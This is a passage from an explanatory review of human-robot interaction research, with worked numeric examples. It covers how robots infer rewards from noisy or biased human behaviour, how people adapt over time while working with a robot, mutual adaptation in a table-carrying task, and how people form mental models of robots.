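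To estimate β, a designer has to fix the scale of the reward in some other way. For example, the designer can give people a task where each option earns a known number of points and see how often they choose the lower-scoring one. That β applies to rewards measured in those points if people care as much about a point in later tasks.

### The case for one fitted parameter

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of calibration in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. Their simulated people gave feedback about routes through a grid of coloured squares, where each colour had its own value. The robot first estimated β from five pieces of feedback on each of four known rewards, then used that estimate to infer an unknown reward from five more pieces. The researchers compared this robot with one that assumed a β of 1 and one that knew the true β. They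 measured how much reward each robot lost by acting on the reward it inferred.

When the simulated people were noisily rational but made many mistakes, the fitted β was much better than the default and almost as good as the true value. Overestimating β did much more harm than underestimating it. This is consistent with the theorem because, with five pieces of feedback and a fixed list of 1,000 candidate rewards, the robot could not freely rescale the reward to make up for the wrong β.

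The harm comes from overconfidence. In the earlier example, a person is walking to either the office or the station, and the right turn at each junction is better by 2. Suppose their β is 0.5, so they take the wrong turn 27% of the time. In about 12% of walks with five junctions, most of their turns will be wrong. If three of the five are wrong, a robot with the correct β gives the wrong destination odds of 2.7 to 1 and may still prepare for both. A robot that assumes a β of 3 gives it odds of about 400 to 1 and will probably prepare for only that one.

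Ghosal and colleagues prove that the probability of a mistake under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises, so they recommend a low β when there is no good estimate. If someone never makes mistakes, the true reward makes their choices at least as likely as random choice would, whatever the β. The paper makes the stronger claim that the true reward is also a best-fitting explanation at any β, but this isn't true in general. If the true difference in reward between two options is 1 and the robot's β is 1, the true reward gives the correct choice a probability of 0.73, while a reward with a difference of 2 gives it 0.88 and so fits better.

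The researchers then gave the simulated people biases that no β can represent exactly. For demonstrations, fitting β reduced the loss when people were short-sighted or cared mainly about the most intense moment, but it made no difference when they were optimistic or pessimistic. The best β for optimists varied with the reward, so a value fitted in one task did not transfer well to another. For extreme optimists, noisy rationality fit poorly whatever the reward. Even where fitting helped, the fitted model often performed much worse than one that included the bias.

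A good fit did not guarantee a correct inference either. Noisy rationality could fit extremely short-sighted people well, and the fitted β barely changed from one reward to another. But almost every candidate reward explained their behavior about equally well, so the robot could not identify the true one.

β also affects what the robot should ask for. Jeon and colleagues' simulated people never erred, and the robot learned most from their demonstrations at first. Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations were the most informative when β was high, while comparisons were more informative when it was low. A demonstration is a choice among a huge number of trajectories, and a careless person will often pick one that reveals little. In a comparison, the robot can choose two options that will be informative whichever one the person picks.

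In the user study, seven people each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five assigned rewards. The researchers fitted β on four of the rewards and tested it on the fifth. The fitted β gave better results than the default for demonstrations and was no worse for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the robot could choose which type of feedback to request.

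Seven people are too few to show how widely this result holds. The researchers also deliberately made demonstrations difficult by using controls that slipped, which may have produced the sort of random error that β describes best. The method requires people to pursue an assigned reward as if it were their own, which Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge may be difficult outside a laboratory.

Still, the results support starting with a single fitted parameter. It needs little data, applies to several types of feedback and reduces the harm from some biases it cannot describe. A designer who knows that people will be optimistic or very short-sighted has good reason to use a more specific model.

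### How a bias can reveal more

Chan and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that a robot with the correct error model can sometimes learn more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one.

They illustrate this with a simulated driver merging into traffic, who may care a little or a lot about speed. A driver who plans far ahead merges between two cars in either case. A short-sighted driver merges if speed matters little, but tries to overtake by driving off the road if it matters a lot. The preference changes only the short-sighted driver's behaviour, so an observer can infer it only from that driver.

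This task had four possible rewards, so a robot that learned nothing would give the true one a probability of about 0.25. The table converts the robot's average score into a typical probability. The last two columns, from a second inference method, show how closely the inferred preferences matched the true ones (1 is a perfect match) and how much of the possible reward a car earned by following them.

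| Steps the driver plans ahead | Typical probability of the true reward | Match with true preferences | Share of reward earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.999 | 94% |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.940 | 98% |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.350 | 86% |

The robot learned almost nothing from the driver who planned seven steps ahead. But a car that used the poorly inferred preferences still earned 86% of the possible reward, because different preferences often lead to similar driving. A large error in the inferred reward therefore does not always reduce performance much in the task where the robot learned it, but it may do more harm in a task where different preferences call for different actions.

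Random errors can be informative too. Someone who always takes the better of two routes reveals which one they prefer but not by how much. If they are noisily rational with a known β of 1, they will take the better route 88% of the time when it is better by 2 points, but only 55% of the time when it is better by 0.2 points. The robot can therefore infer the size of the preference from how often they take each route, although it may need many observations.

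In the random environments, every type of bias except loss aversion was, at some strength, more informative than perfect rationality. But Chan and colleagues chose the most informative strength for each type, and many other strengths made inference worse, so the result does not show that biased people are usually easier to understand. All the people were simulated, and the robot knew exactly how they erred. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a robot would need a precise model of someone's bias to gain from it. They suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task, but did not test this.

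### A low β as a warning

A robot will often have a poor error model and no precise one to replace it, so it would help if the robot could at least detect that its model is poor. In the 2019 talk, Dragan proposed that robots infer β together with the reward and treat β as a measure of confidence in their own model. If a person seems to be making too many mistakes, the robot should take this as a sign that its model may be wrong.

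Suppose the robot believes that a person is walking to the office, for which turning left is better by 2. It considers two values of β, 2 and 0.1, equally likely. The person turns right. The calculation is:

| β | Probability before | Chance of turning right | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.018 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.450 | 0.96 |

One action that looks wrong raises the probability of the low β from 0.50 to 0.96. An action that looks correct would have raised the probability of the high β only to 0.64, because people with a low β also turn left more than half the time. After one turn that looks wrong, it would take six that look correct to make the high β more likely than the low one.

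The robot also makes less confident predictions. At the next junction with the same stakes, it gives the left turn a probability of 0.57, down from 0.77 before the person turned right. A drone flying near the person would now leave room for both paths. If the robot were also unsure of the person's goal, it would learn less from each turn.

A robot can't tell from a low β alone why a person's actions don't fit its model. The person may be distracted, or carefully walking around a puddle that the robot can't see. In the second case, a better model could predict their behaviour quite well. Until the robot has one, slowing down or asking a question is sensible in either case.

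The warning can also fail to appear. If the robot's candidate rewards include a preference for the slow route, a commuter who takes that route by mistake will look like a rational person who prefers it, and β will stay high. The robot detects a problem only when none of its candidate rewards explains the behaviour well. The scale of the reward must be fixed too. Otherwise the robot could explain a run of odd choices by scaling down the reward, as if the person didn't care much about the outcome, instead of lowering β.

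### Learning the connection from known rewards

A designer can try to learn an error model from examples instead of writing one by hand. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) collect behaviour from many tasks with known rewards and train a neural network to infer the reward from the behaviour. They avoid assumed models partly because Hong and colleagues (2023) found that, in tasks with continuous actions, even a tiny error in such a model can cause an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward.

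The first part of the network condenses several trajectories from the same task into a list of numbers that describes the task. The second part uses this list to predict the reward in any situation. Training minimises the squared difference between the predicted and true rewards. The method learns to infer the reward from people's behaviour without learning an explicit rule for how they err.

This avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's problem because the rewards in the training data are known independently of the behaviour. If demonstrators always reach for the mirror image of their goal, the examples will show this, and the network can learn to reverse it. The method relies on new people erring in the same ways as those in the training data, and people who are still learning to work with the robot may not.

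Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the inferred reward approaches the average of the rewards the behaviour could indicate, weighted by their probabilities. A robot that maximises this average does as well as possible given what it has seen. The proof assumes, among other things, that training finds the best possible network and that the true reward changes smoothly.

The researchers tested the method on simulated robot arms that had to reach a target or pick up an object and place it there. In one test, the demonstrator gestured towards the target without touching the object. A robot that learned from these gestures ended up, on average, 82% closer to the goal than it started, compared with 90% for a robot trained on the true reward. Methods that imitate the demonstrator made no progress.

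In a harder test, the demonstrator circled around the wrong position. The table shows the same measure of progress, where 1 means reaching the goal, for different amounts of training data.

| Training tasks | Situations with known reward, per task | Reaching | Picking and placing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 320 | 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| 1,280 | 10,000 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| True reward given | – | 0.96 | 0.90 |

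The method worked with relatively little data for reaching but needed much more for picking and placing. The proof assumes a smooth reward, and the reward for picking and placing is also not smooth because it includes a large bonus at the moment of success. When the training data did not cover every situation the robot might explore, the robot sometimes found situations where the predicted reward was high but the true reward was not.

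Schwarzer and colleagues also compared their method with an earlier one by Shah and colleagues (2019), which uses known rewards to learn a planner and then infers reward from behaviour. On the grid tasks designed for the earlier method, the new one did at least as well for every simulated bias, including short-sightedness and overconfidence. Schwarzer and colleagues conjecture that their direct approach may do better because it avoids errors in learning the planner.

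The demonstrators in these experiments were all computer programs, so researchers knew their rewards exactly. Researchers can assign people a task and record what they do, but participants may also want to save effort or finish early. Chan and colleagues point out that biases can affect people's reports as well as their actions, so asking participants what they want may not reveal their true rewards either.

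## Why people keep changing when they work with a robot

The error models described so far assume that a person's behavior stays fixed while the robot observes it. But someone who works with a robot may behave quite differently after a week, even if they still want the same things. Adaptation is a change in a person's policy that results from experience with the robot. A robot that ignores adaptation will base its predictions on outdated recordings and may mistake something the person has learned for a new preference.

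### Four changes that look alike

Suppose a person and a robot arm pack boxes together. On Monday, the person fills each box and tapes it shut. On Friday, they fill a box, slide it to the robot for taping and start on the next one. At least four changes could explain this:

- They have learned the task. They now know that hand-taped boxes tend to come open, so they would leave the taping to any machine that can do it.
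- They have learned how the robot behaves. On Monday, they did not know that it tapes any box within its reach.
- They have adjusted their strategy. They always knew that the robot would tape a box, but only later worked out that they could fill the next one in the meantime.
- Their trust or preferences have changed. They may have become willing to rely on the robot, or grown tired of taping.

Practice alone can make someone better at a task, so greater skill counts as adaptation only if the robot caused it. A researcher could check this by comparing people who practised with the robot and people who practised without it. Other tests help to separate the explanations:

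| Possible change | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the task | Have the person pack boxes alone | They work faster or better than on Monday |
| Learning how the robot behaves | Ask the person each day what the robot will do next | Their predictions improve as their behaviour changes |
| Adjusting strategy | Compare those predictions with the person's actions | The predictions were right from the start, but the actions changed later |
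| Trust | Let the person check the robot's taping, at a small cost in time | They check less often, although they expect as many failures as before |
| Preference | Offer a choice between filling and taping with the robot switched off | They avoid taping then too |

Several of these changes can happen at once, so a positive result on one test does not rule out other changes. A test can also alter what it measures. Asking someone to predict the robot's next move may make them think about the robot for the first time, so a careful study would ask only some participants.

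Researchers sometimes use "co-learning" and "co-adaptation" interchangeably, according to *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (Kumar, Chen and Wang, 2024), a review of work from before January 2024. Under one definition cited in the review, partners in co-adaptation adjust their behaviour to the task and to each other, and co-learning adds a stage in which they communicate to keep up whatever worked.

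Kumar and colleagues classified about 84% of the papers in their review as describing adaptation in both directions. That figure is weak evidence of how often people adapt, because the review set out to find two-way adaptation. Many of the studies were also small, including some with two, seven and ten people, although one had 170.

### The argument for continual change

People may keep changing when they work with a robot because they act partly on what they expect it to do, they learn what to expect from experience, and the robot changes too. If so, behaviour recorded with one robot may not predict behaviour with another, or with the same robot after a software update. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2017) models this adaptation by making the person's policy depend on the history of the robot's actions as well as on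 the present situation.

Suppose a cleaner and a robot keep meeting at a narrow doorway. If the cleaner goes first, they gain 2 points if the robot stops and lose 4 if it doesn't. Waiting is worth 0. If the cleaner thinks the robot will stop with probability p, going first is worth 2p − 4(1 − p), or 6p − 4. The cleaner chooses by noisy rationality with a β of 1 and estimates p by counting, starting as if they had already seen the robot stop once and fail to stop once.

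| What the cleaner has seen | Estimate of p | Chance of going first |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 8 stops | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 98 stops | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| 8 stops, then 8 failures to stop by a new robot | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 98 stops, then 8 failures to stop by a new robot | 0.92 | 0.82 |

The cleaner's probability of going first rises from 0.27 to 0.80, although their reward and β stay the same. A robot that ignored the cleaner's expectations and kept β fixed at 1 would infer that the value of going first had risen from −1 to 1.4, as if the cleaner had become more impatient.

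Some people act on their expectations more than others. In Lin and colleagues' bracing experiment, only half of the participants responded to the chance of a push. A change in the robot's behaviour might make little difference to people like the other half.

There is also evidence that people learn from experience what a robot can do, though perhaps unevenly. In a doctoral thesis with the same title as the 2017 paper, Nikolaidis (2017) models a person who starts with wrong beliefs about the results of the robot's actions. Each time the robot acts, the person has a fixed probability of learning that action's true results and otherwise learns nothing. If that probability is 0.3, about 24% of people would still misunderstand an action after seeing it four times. In a table-clearing experiment, teams performed better when the robot planned for this partial learning than when it assumed people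 adapt completely.

Some robots are designed to revise their plans after every round of a task, while others follow a fixed policy, which gives people something stable to learn. A manufacturer can also change a robot's behaviour overnight with an update.

One objection is that people soon settle into a routine. Cuellar, Hagenow and Shah (2026), in *Multi-Cycle Spatio-Temporal Adaptation in Human-Robot Teaming*, cite evidence of entrainment, in which people who repeat a task together fall into a regular pattern of movement and timing. Studies have also found entrainment between people and robots, although Cuellar and colleagues say it is limited to short motions that people repeat precisely. The cleaner also settles down. The first 8 stops raise the chance of going first by 0.53, and the next 90 by only 0.07.

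This objection weakens the claim that people never stop changing. The claim now holds only if the robot also keeps changing or something else, such as fatigue, disturbs the routine. But recordings from one robot may still fail to predict behaviour with another. The cleaner's routine is stable because the first robot reliably stops. With a robot that doesn't stop, the routine is wrong, and a well-established routine takes longer to undo. The counting rule predicts that a cleaner who has seen the first robot stop 98 times will still step in front of the new one 82% of the time after it has failed to stop 8 times. A real person would probably react faster, since one near miss may outweigh many uneventful meetings.

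### When to insist and when to yield

*Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation* (Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov et al., 2016) models one kind of adaptation, in which a person gives up their own plan for the robot's. In its example, a person and a robot carry a table out of a room, with the robot facing either the door or the room. Facing the door is better because the robot's sensor can then see the exit, but the person doesn't know this and may prefer the other orientation. At each step, both choose a direction to rotate the table, and it moves only if they choose the same one.

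In the bounded-memory adaptation model, a person who sees the robot following a different plan from their own switches to the robot's plan at the next step with a probability called their adaptability. Otherwise, they keep to their own plan. The model also allows a small chance of a random action.

The robot can't observe adaptability directly, so it infers it from what the person does. The first clash tells it nothing, because the person has not yet seen the robot's plan. Suppose that after this clash the robot considers adaptabilities of 0.25 and 0.75 equally likely. It insists on its plan, and the person refuses to switch. The probability of a refusal is 0.75 for the less adaptable person and 0.25 for the more adaptable one, so Bayes' rule gives the lower value a probability of

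(0.5 × 0.75) ÷ (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 0.75

A second refusal raises it to (0.75 × 0.75) ÷ (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25) = 0.90.

The robot decides whether to insist again by weighing the chance of a better result against the risk of wasting a step in another clash. Suppose the better orientation earns 2 points more than the other and each wasted step loses 1 point. Assume also that the table moves at once if the robot yields, and that a person who switches does not switch back. The expected gain from insisting once more and then yielding is 2 × (the chance of a switch) − 1 × (the chance of a refusal).

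| Refusals so far | Probability that adaptability is 0.25 | Chance that the person switches next | Expected gain from insisting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.27 | −0.20 |

The robot should therefore insist until the person has refused twice, then yield. If the better orientation were worth 10 points more, the robot would never yield, because even the less adaptable person has a one-in-four chance of switching. If it were worth only half a point more, the robot would yield immediately. Nikolaidis describes the same pattern in the full model. The robot always insists if its goal is much better and the penalty for disagreement is almost zero, and always yields if the penalty is very large. Between these extremes, its choice depends on the person's adaptability.

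The candidate values for adaptability also affect how soon the robot yields. The robot in the experiments considered five levels, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. If these start out equally likely, a single refusal lowers the estimated chance that the person will switch from 0.50 to 0.25, because it rules out a fully adaptable person and makes a completely stubborn one more likely. With the payoffs in the table, the robot would then yield after one refusal instead of two.

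"Bounded memory" is the assumption that the person responds only to the last few steps. It keeps the calculation manageable, because with two plans each additional step of memory multiplies the number of cases by four. Nikolaidis and colleagues first tried a memory of one step in a pilot study with 30 people. In 23% of cases, the person and the robot kept switching plans at the same time, like two pedestrians who both step aside in the same direction. When the person went back to their original plan, that was also the plan the robot had just used, so the robot inferred that they were adapting. With a memory of three steps, the robot could recognise that they were returning to their own plan.

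### Results with people

The main experiment had 69 participants from Mechanical Turk, who chose rotations by clicking buttons and watched videos of the table moving. The researchers told them that the table was already turned slightly towards the worse orientation, and kept only those who preferred it. Participants worked with one of three robots:

| Robot | How it behaved | People who ended with the better orientation |
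|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Always insisted | 100%, since they could not finish otherwise |
| Mutual adaptation | Insisted or yielded, depending on estimated adaptability | 57% |
| Cross-training | Swapped roles with the person to learn their preference, then followed it | 26% |

Nikolaidis and colleagues report the difference between the last two robots as significant (p = 0.036). The percentages correspond to 13 and 6 people out of 23, and a standard correction for small samples would raise the p-value to about 0.07. The direction of the result is unsurprising, because the cross-training robot learned what people preferred and then did it.

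Participants rated the mutual-adaptation robot as more trustworthy than the fixed one (p = 0.048). They did not report significantly more satisfaction or better collaboration, so the evidence that yielding improved the experience is modest. They rated the mutual-adaptation robot no more than half a point worse, on a five-point scale, than the cross-training robot, which followed their preferences. By sometimes insisting, the mutual-adaptation robot got better results than the cross-training robot without a large loss of trust.

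Participants' comments suggest why some of them switched. A few guessed that there was no room to turn the table the other way or that the robot could not move backwards. These people may have changed their beliefs about the robot, while others may have just gone along with it to finish the task. The model treats both as adaptability, but the difference matters if the robot later turns the table the other way, because that would refute the belief that it can't.

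The 2017 paper by Nikolaidis and colleagues describes a similar experiment in which people used a joystick to guide a robot arm towards one of two bottles. The arm first moved straight ahead, which showed whether the person would follow the robot's lead before the robot had to commit to a bottle. Teams did better with this robot than with one that adapted only to the person, and people trusted the two about equally. A robot that ignored the person and always went to the better bottle performed best by definition, but people trusted it less.

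The thesis also reports two follow-up studies of whether adaptability lasts. In one, 43 people carried the table repeatedly. Nikolaidis expected that people who had refused to adapt would come to trust a robot that yielded to them and then be more willing to follow it, but the results did not support this.

In the other experiment, 58 people carried the table and then met a robot in a hallway, where one of them had to change sides. Of those who had insisted on their own plan with the table, 79% did not adapt in the hallway either, while only 50% of those who had adapted did so again. Refusing to adapt in one task therefore helped predict refusal in the next, but a robot that assumed an adaptable person would stay adaptable would have been wrong half the time. The model of the table task treats adaptability as constant, which may be reasonable for a few turns of a table. A model in a later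 chapter of the thesis lets it vary.

Nikolaidis and colleagues think the model suits fairly fast tasks with clear steps. They expect more complicated adaptation in a game like poker, where people think about a long history and each other's beliefs. The model also requires the robot to start with a list of possible plans and scores showing which is better.

### Flat scores and changing roles

A team's score can stay the same while the person's behaviour changes. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2026) present software for experiments with people and AI agents, and demonstrate it with the cooking game Overcooked. In one study, 23 people each played 20 episodes with an agent that had learned by playing with itself and no longer changed. The team's score did not change significantly, but people delivered a growing share of the dishes. In a separate study, 18 pairs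 of people improved steadily.

Because the agent's policy was fixed, the shift in deliveries must have started with the people. McDonald and Gonzalez suggest that people were still learning, but that the agent masked their improvement because it could do most of the work alone. This can't be the whole explanation, because teams still had room to improve. Two copies of the agent delivered about 7.5 dishes per episode, substantially more than a person and an agent together. People may have become faster while taking over work that the agent would have done anyway. For example, if a person goes from delivering one of the team's five dishes to delivering two, and the agent goes from four to three, the score stays the same.

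The study can't determine which of the four changes occurred. Players may have become better at the controls, learned that the agent would fill the pot, adjusted their plans to it or come to prefer delivering. The bonus of $0.03 per dish delivered may also have encouraged some players to deliver if they thought that only their own deliveries counted. The website showed a simulated waiting room before the game, so some may have believed that their partner was human. A final episode with an unfamiliar agent would have helped to show how much of the change was specific to the first agent. McDonald and Gonzalez present the studies as demonstrations of the software, not as definitive psychological experiments.

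People don't always change noticeably in a short session. In the same paper, 20 people played 30 points of a volleyball game against a trained agent, and the length of the rallies barely changed. The researchers attribute this to the game's speed and unintuitive physics.

Cuellar and colleagues studied how a robot can benefit when people behave consistently. Their system, RAPIDDS, is for tasks that a person and a robot repeat many times, as in a factory. After each cycle, it updates its estimates of how long the person takes over each job and where they move while doing it. It then plans who will do which job, in what order and with what robot motions, to save time and keep the person and robot apart. In the early cycles, it varies who does what to learn more about the person.

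In the painting task, the person secured a workpiece with one hand while the robot collected paint from trays on the left and right. The robot had to choose its first tray before it could see which hand the person would use. After learning that someone used their left hand, it could visit the left tray earlier and be out of the way in time.

Thirty-two people did seven rounds with each of four versions of the robot. Learning people's movements kept the robot farther from them (p < 0.001), and learning their timing reduced the time spent (p < 0.005). People also preferred the versions that learned their movements.

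These results show that a robot can learn a stable routine from a few cycles and plan around it, but not that people settle into one by themselves. Before the test, Cuellar and colleagues told participants which hand to use and how fast to brush, then trained them until they performed consistently, which typically took five to eight rounds. The researchers acknowledge that their system assumes people behave consistently, and that fatigue or reactions to the robot may change their behaviour. They suggest that a future robot could detect such a change and ask the person about it.

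### Inferring what a learner wants

Reward inference is also harder when the person is still learning, because their early choices reflect what they believed at the time. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who tries several genres of film before discovering they like thrillers most. The person knows how much they enjoyed each film, but the recommender sees only what they chose. The researchers study what the recommender can infer under two assumptions about how the person learns.

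One assumption is that the person is a no-regret learner. Regret is the total reward they have lost by not choosing the best option every time. A no-regret learner's average regret per choice shrinks towards zero, although the total may keep growing. For example, if total regret is at most the square root of the number of choices, it is at most 10 after 100 choices and 100 after 10,000. The average is then at most 0.1 after 100 choices and 0.01 after 10,000.

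For this learner, the recommender can assume that the person's latest choice is their favourite, which keeps it one step behind them. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, its total loss is at most the person's own limit on regret, plus 1 for its first guess. In a task with many situations, it can copy the person's latest action in each one, and the limit then adds 1 for each situation.

However, the recommender can't learn how much the person likes the other options. Someone who watches only thrillers may love them and dislike everything else, or may enjoy all genres equally. They have no regret about their choices in either case, so the recommender can't tell from those choices which is true. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that for any method of inference, there is a no-regret learner for whom the method's errors never shrink to zero.

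The other assumption is that the person chooses by noisy rationality, using their current estimate of each reward instead of its true value. These estimates must approach the true rewards fast enough for the average error to shrink towards zero. The researchers also assume that the recommender knows β. The recommender counts how often the person has chosen each option and works out which rewards would produce those frequencies. Once the person has tried every option, this method guarantees that, with high probability, the average error in the inferred rewards also shrinks towards zero, provided no option becomes too rare.

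This method gives every past choice equal weight, just as if the person had never changed. The guarantee therefore shows that treating a learner as fixed can do little harm in the long run. In the short run, it can do a lot. Suppose thrillers are really better than comedies by 2 points for someone with a β of 1, but for their first 50 choices they believe the opposite. They then learn the truth all at once. On average, the recommender would infer:

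| Choices observed | Share of thrillers | Inferred advantage of thrillers |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.12 | −2.0 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.0 |
| 200 | 0.69 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.84 | 1.7 |

After 100 choices, the recommender estimates that the person is indifferent, although they held one opinion and then the opposite one. Even after 1,000 choices, it underestimates the preference. Using only choices 51 to 100 would make the estimate about right on average, but with a typical random error of about 0.4. A shorter window would drop the early mistakes sooner but increase the random error. The recommender also isn't told when the person stopped learning, so it can't reliably pick which choices to ignore.

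The guarantee is weaker for options that people rarely choose. If thrillers are better by 2 points, someone with a β of 1 picks a comedy 12% of the time, but someone with a β of 3 does so only 0.25% of the time. The limit on the error is about sixteen times as large for the second person. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave open whether a recommender can match a noisily rational learner's choice probabilities with a similar guarantee.

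The theory covers only people who eventually learn the true value of each action. People who misjudge a control, for example, may never learn it. The researchers did not test the theory on human data, and they leave models of people with limited reasoning ability to future work.

The recommender in this theory also only watches, so the values the person is learning don't change. At the doorway, the value of going first depends on whether the robot stops. If the robot changes its policy in response to the cleaner, that value changes before the cleaner has finished learning it, and the cleaner's estimates may never converge. A robot can avoid part of this problem by modeling what the cleaner wants, such as saving time without a collision, separately from what they expect the robot to do. What the cleaner wants may stay the same while their expectations change, but the robot has to infer both.

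## How people form mental models of machines

The cleaner's choice at the doorway depended on one expectation, how likely the robot was to stop. People usually hold many more expectations about a machine. A mental model of a robot is a person's picture of what it can do, what it is trying to do and what it will do next. It can include wrong beliefs about controls, like the pilot's belief about the thruster. *A Survey of Mental Modeling Techniques in Human–Robot Teaming* (Tabrez, Luebbers and Hayes, 2020) traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that the mind contains a "small-scale model" of reality and uses it to predict events.

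The roboticist Serena Booth points out in MIT's *How to help humans understand robots* that people form mental models of robots whether or not anyone helps them. These models are often wrong. According to HRI's *Workshop on Mental Models of Robots* (2020), people tend to assume too much about robots because they have little experience of them and judge them by their design. They may then misjudge how far to trust a robot, blame it for errors it didn't make or stop using it.

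### Who models whom

When a person and a robot meet, there are three models to keep apart:

| Model | At the doorway | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's model of the person | The cleaner wants to save time and avoid a collision | What the cleaner will do |
| The person's model of the robot | The robot stops about half the time | What the robot will do, as far as the cleaner knows |
| The robot's model of the person's model | The cleaner thinks that the robot stops about half the time | How the cleaner will respond to the robot, and what will surprise them |

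Tabrez and colleagues call the top row's model first-order and the bottom row's model second-order. A robot cannot observe the person's own model directly, so it has to estimate that model to use it.

Suppose the robot always stops, but the cleaner has never met it and thinks it stops half the time. If the robot knows what the cleaner wants but assumes the cleaner shares its knowledge, it calculates that going first is worth 2 points to the cleaner and predicts that the cleaner will do so with probability 0.88. Given what the cleaner believes, going first is worth −1, and the cleaner does so with probability 0.27. The robot therefore stops to let the cleaner through, and most of the time they both wait. A robot with a second-order model, which includes the cleaner's beliefs about the robot, would have predicted this.

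The robot can estimate what the cleaner expects from what the cleaner does. In a method by Brooks and Szafir that Tabrez and colleagues describe, the robot compares a person's actions with what a noisily rational person would do under different beliefs about the robot. Suppose the robot considers it equally likely that the cleaner puts the chance of a stop at 0.5 or at 0.9. If the cleaner waits, the probability that the cleaner holds the lower estimate rises to 0.79.

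The cleaner might wait because they think the robot expects them to wait, and game theorists extend this kind of reasoning to any number of levels. Each further level adds something the robot can't observe, so the robot needs more evidence to infer it.

Roboticists often use "mental model" and "theory of mind" interchangeably, but only theory of mind requires explaining behaviour by goals, beliefs and intentions. A person can have a mental model of a robot arm, and predict a good deal about it, by knowing only that it reaches 80 centimetres and pauses between boxes. Much of the disagreement about how people understand robots concerns how often people attribute mental states to robots and whether robots should attribute them to people.

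### Reading a goal from a movement

A person watching a robot arm move towards two cups can infer its goal the way a robot infers a walker's destination, by considering which goal would make the movement sensible. Baker and colleagues modelled how people do this by assuming that an agent plans roughly rationally and using Bayes' rule to infer its goal from its actions. In a later version, called Bayesian theory of mind, the observer infers beliefs and goals together. If a robot opens an empty cupboard, for example, the observer might conclude that it is looking for a cup and has outdated information about where the cups are.

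A robot can choose movements that make its goal easier to infer. Dragan and colleagues distinguished predictable movements from legible ones. A movement is predictable if it matches what someone who already knows the goal would expect, and legible if someone who doesn't know the goal can infer it from the movement.

Suppose two cups stand close together and the robot is reaching for the right-hand one. The arm can begin with a slight or a wide swing to either side. A slight swing to the right gives the best path. A slight swing to the left is 0.5 points worse, a wide swing to the right is 1 point worse, and a wide swing to the left is 3 points worse. For the left-hand cup, these values are mirrored. The observer considers both cups equally likely to be the target and assumes a β of 1.

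| Opening move | Chance of the move if the goal is the right cup | Probability of the right cup after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly right | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Slightly left | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Wide right | 0.18 | 0.88 |
| Wide left | 0.02 | 0.12 |

The slight swing is the most predictable move, but it leaves the observer unsure of the goal. The wide swing loses the robot a point but makes the goal much clearer. If the observer already knows the goal, the wide swing wastes time and may even look like a fault.

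The same reasoning can help a robot choose which examples of its behaviour to show someone. Huang and colleagues assumed that people infer a robot's objective, with some noise, from what it does, and searched for the situations where its behaviour would reveal the most about that objective. For example, a delivery robot in an empty corridor takes the shortest route whether or not its objective includes keeping its distance from people. If a group is standing in the corridor, a detour shows that it does. In related work, Huang and colleagues selected "critical states", where the robot's best action is much better than the alternatives.

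People may learn to predict a robot by working out its objectives, or they may use a simpler method, imitation, in which they expect the robot to repeat what it did in similar situations. Lage and colleagues compared these two assumptions. Which examples are useful depends on the method people use. One revealing detour could teach a great deal to someone who is working out the robot's objectives, but someone who relies on imitation needs to see situations like the ones they will face.

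An experiment by Dragan and Srinivasa suggests that people need more help than an ideal Bayesian observer would. They showed people a robot's motions towards various goals, then asked them to predict its motion in a new case by choosing from three candidates. Booth, Sharma and colleagues (2022) report in *Revisiting Human-Robot Teaching and Learning Through the Lens of Human Concept Learning* that seeing the example motions improved people's accuracy, but by less than Dragan and Srinivasa had expected. People also predicted humanlike motions better than motions that favoured the shoulder over the wrist.

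Both kinds of motion were optimal by some standard. An observer who had considered the shoulder rule could have learned it from the examples, but it may never have occurred to people that an arm would move that way. Assuming that a robot acts sensibly helps people only if the robot's standard of sensible behavior matches theirs.

### Why ten good examples can teach nothing

People can also learn a rule for what a robot does without asking why. Suppose a robot picks up only small red cups. Someone watching it considers four rules: it picks up any cup, any red cup, any small cup, or only small red cups.

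| What the person has seen | Rules that still fit |
|---|---|
| The robot takes ten small red cups | All four |
| It then leaves a large red cup | Small cups; small red cups |
| It then leaves a small blue cup | Small red cups |

A person watching a robot that takes only small red cups learns no more from the tenth such cup than from the first, because the robot would take it under every rule the person might be considering. If the robot then leaves a large red cup, the person learns that size matters, and if it leaves a small blue one, that colour matters too. A large blue cup would be a poor substitute for either because it differs in both size and colour, so when the robot leaves it, the person can rule out only "any cup".

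Booth and colleagues draw on the variation theory of learning, which education researchers developed to explain how students separate what matters from incidental detail. The theory calls colour an aspect and red a feature of that aspect. To learn which aspects matter, a person has to see them vary, and the theory prescribes an order for each one. For the size of the cups, it would be:

1. Repetition: the robot takes the same small red cup several times.
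2. Contrast: only the size changes, so a large red cup follows a small red one.
3. Generalisation: the size stays small while other aspects change, such as the shape of the cup or its place on the table.
4. Fusion: everything varies at once, as it would in a real kitchen.

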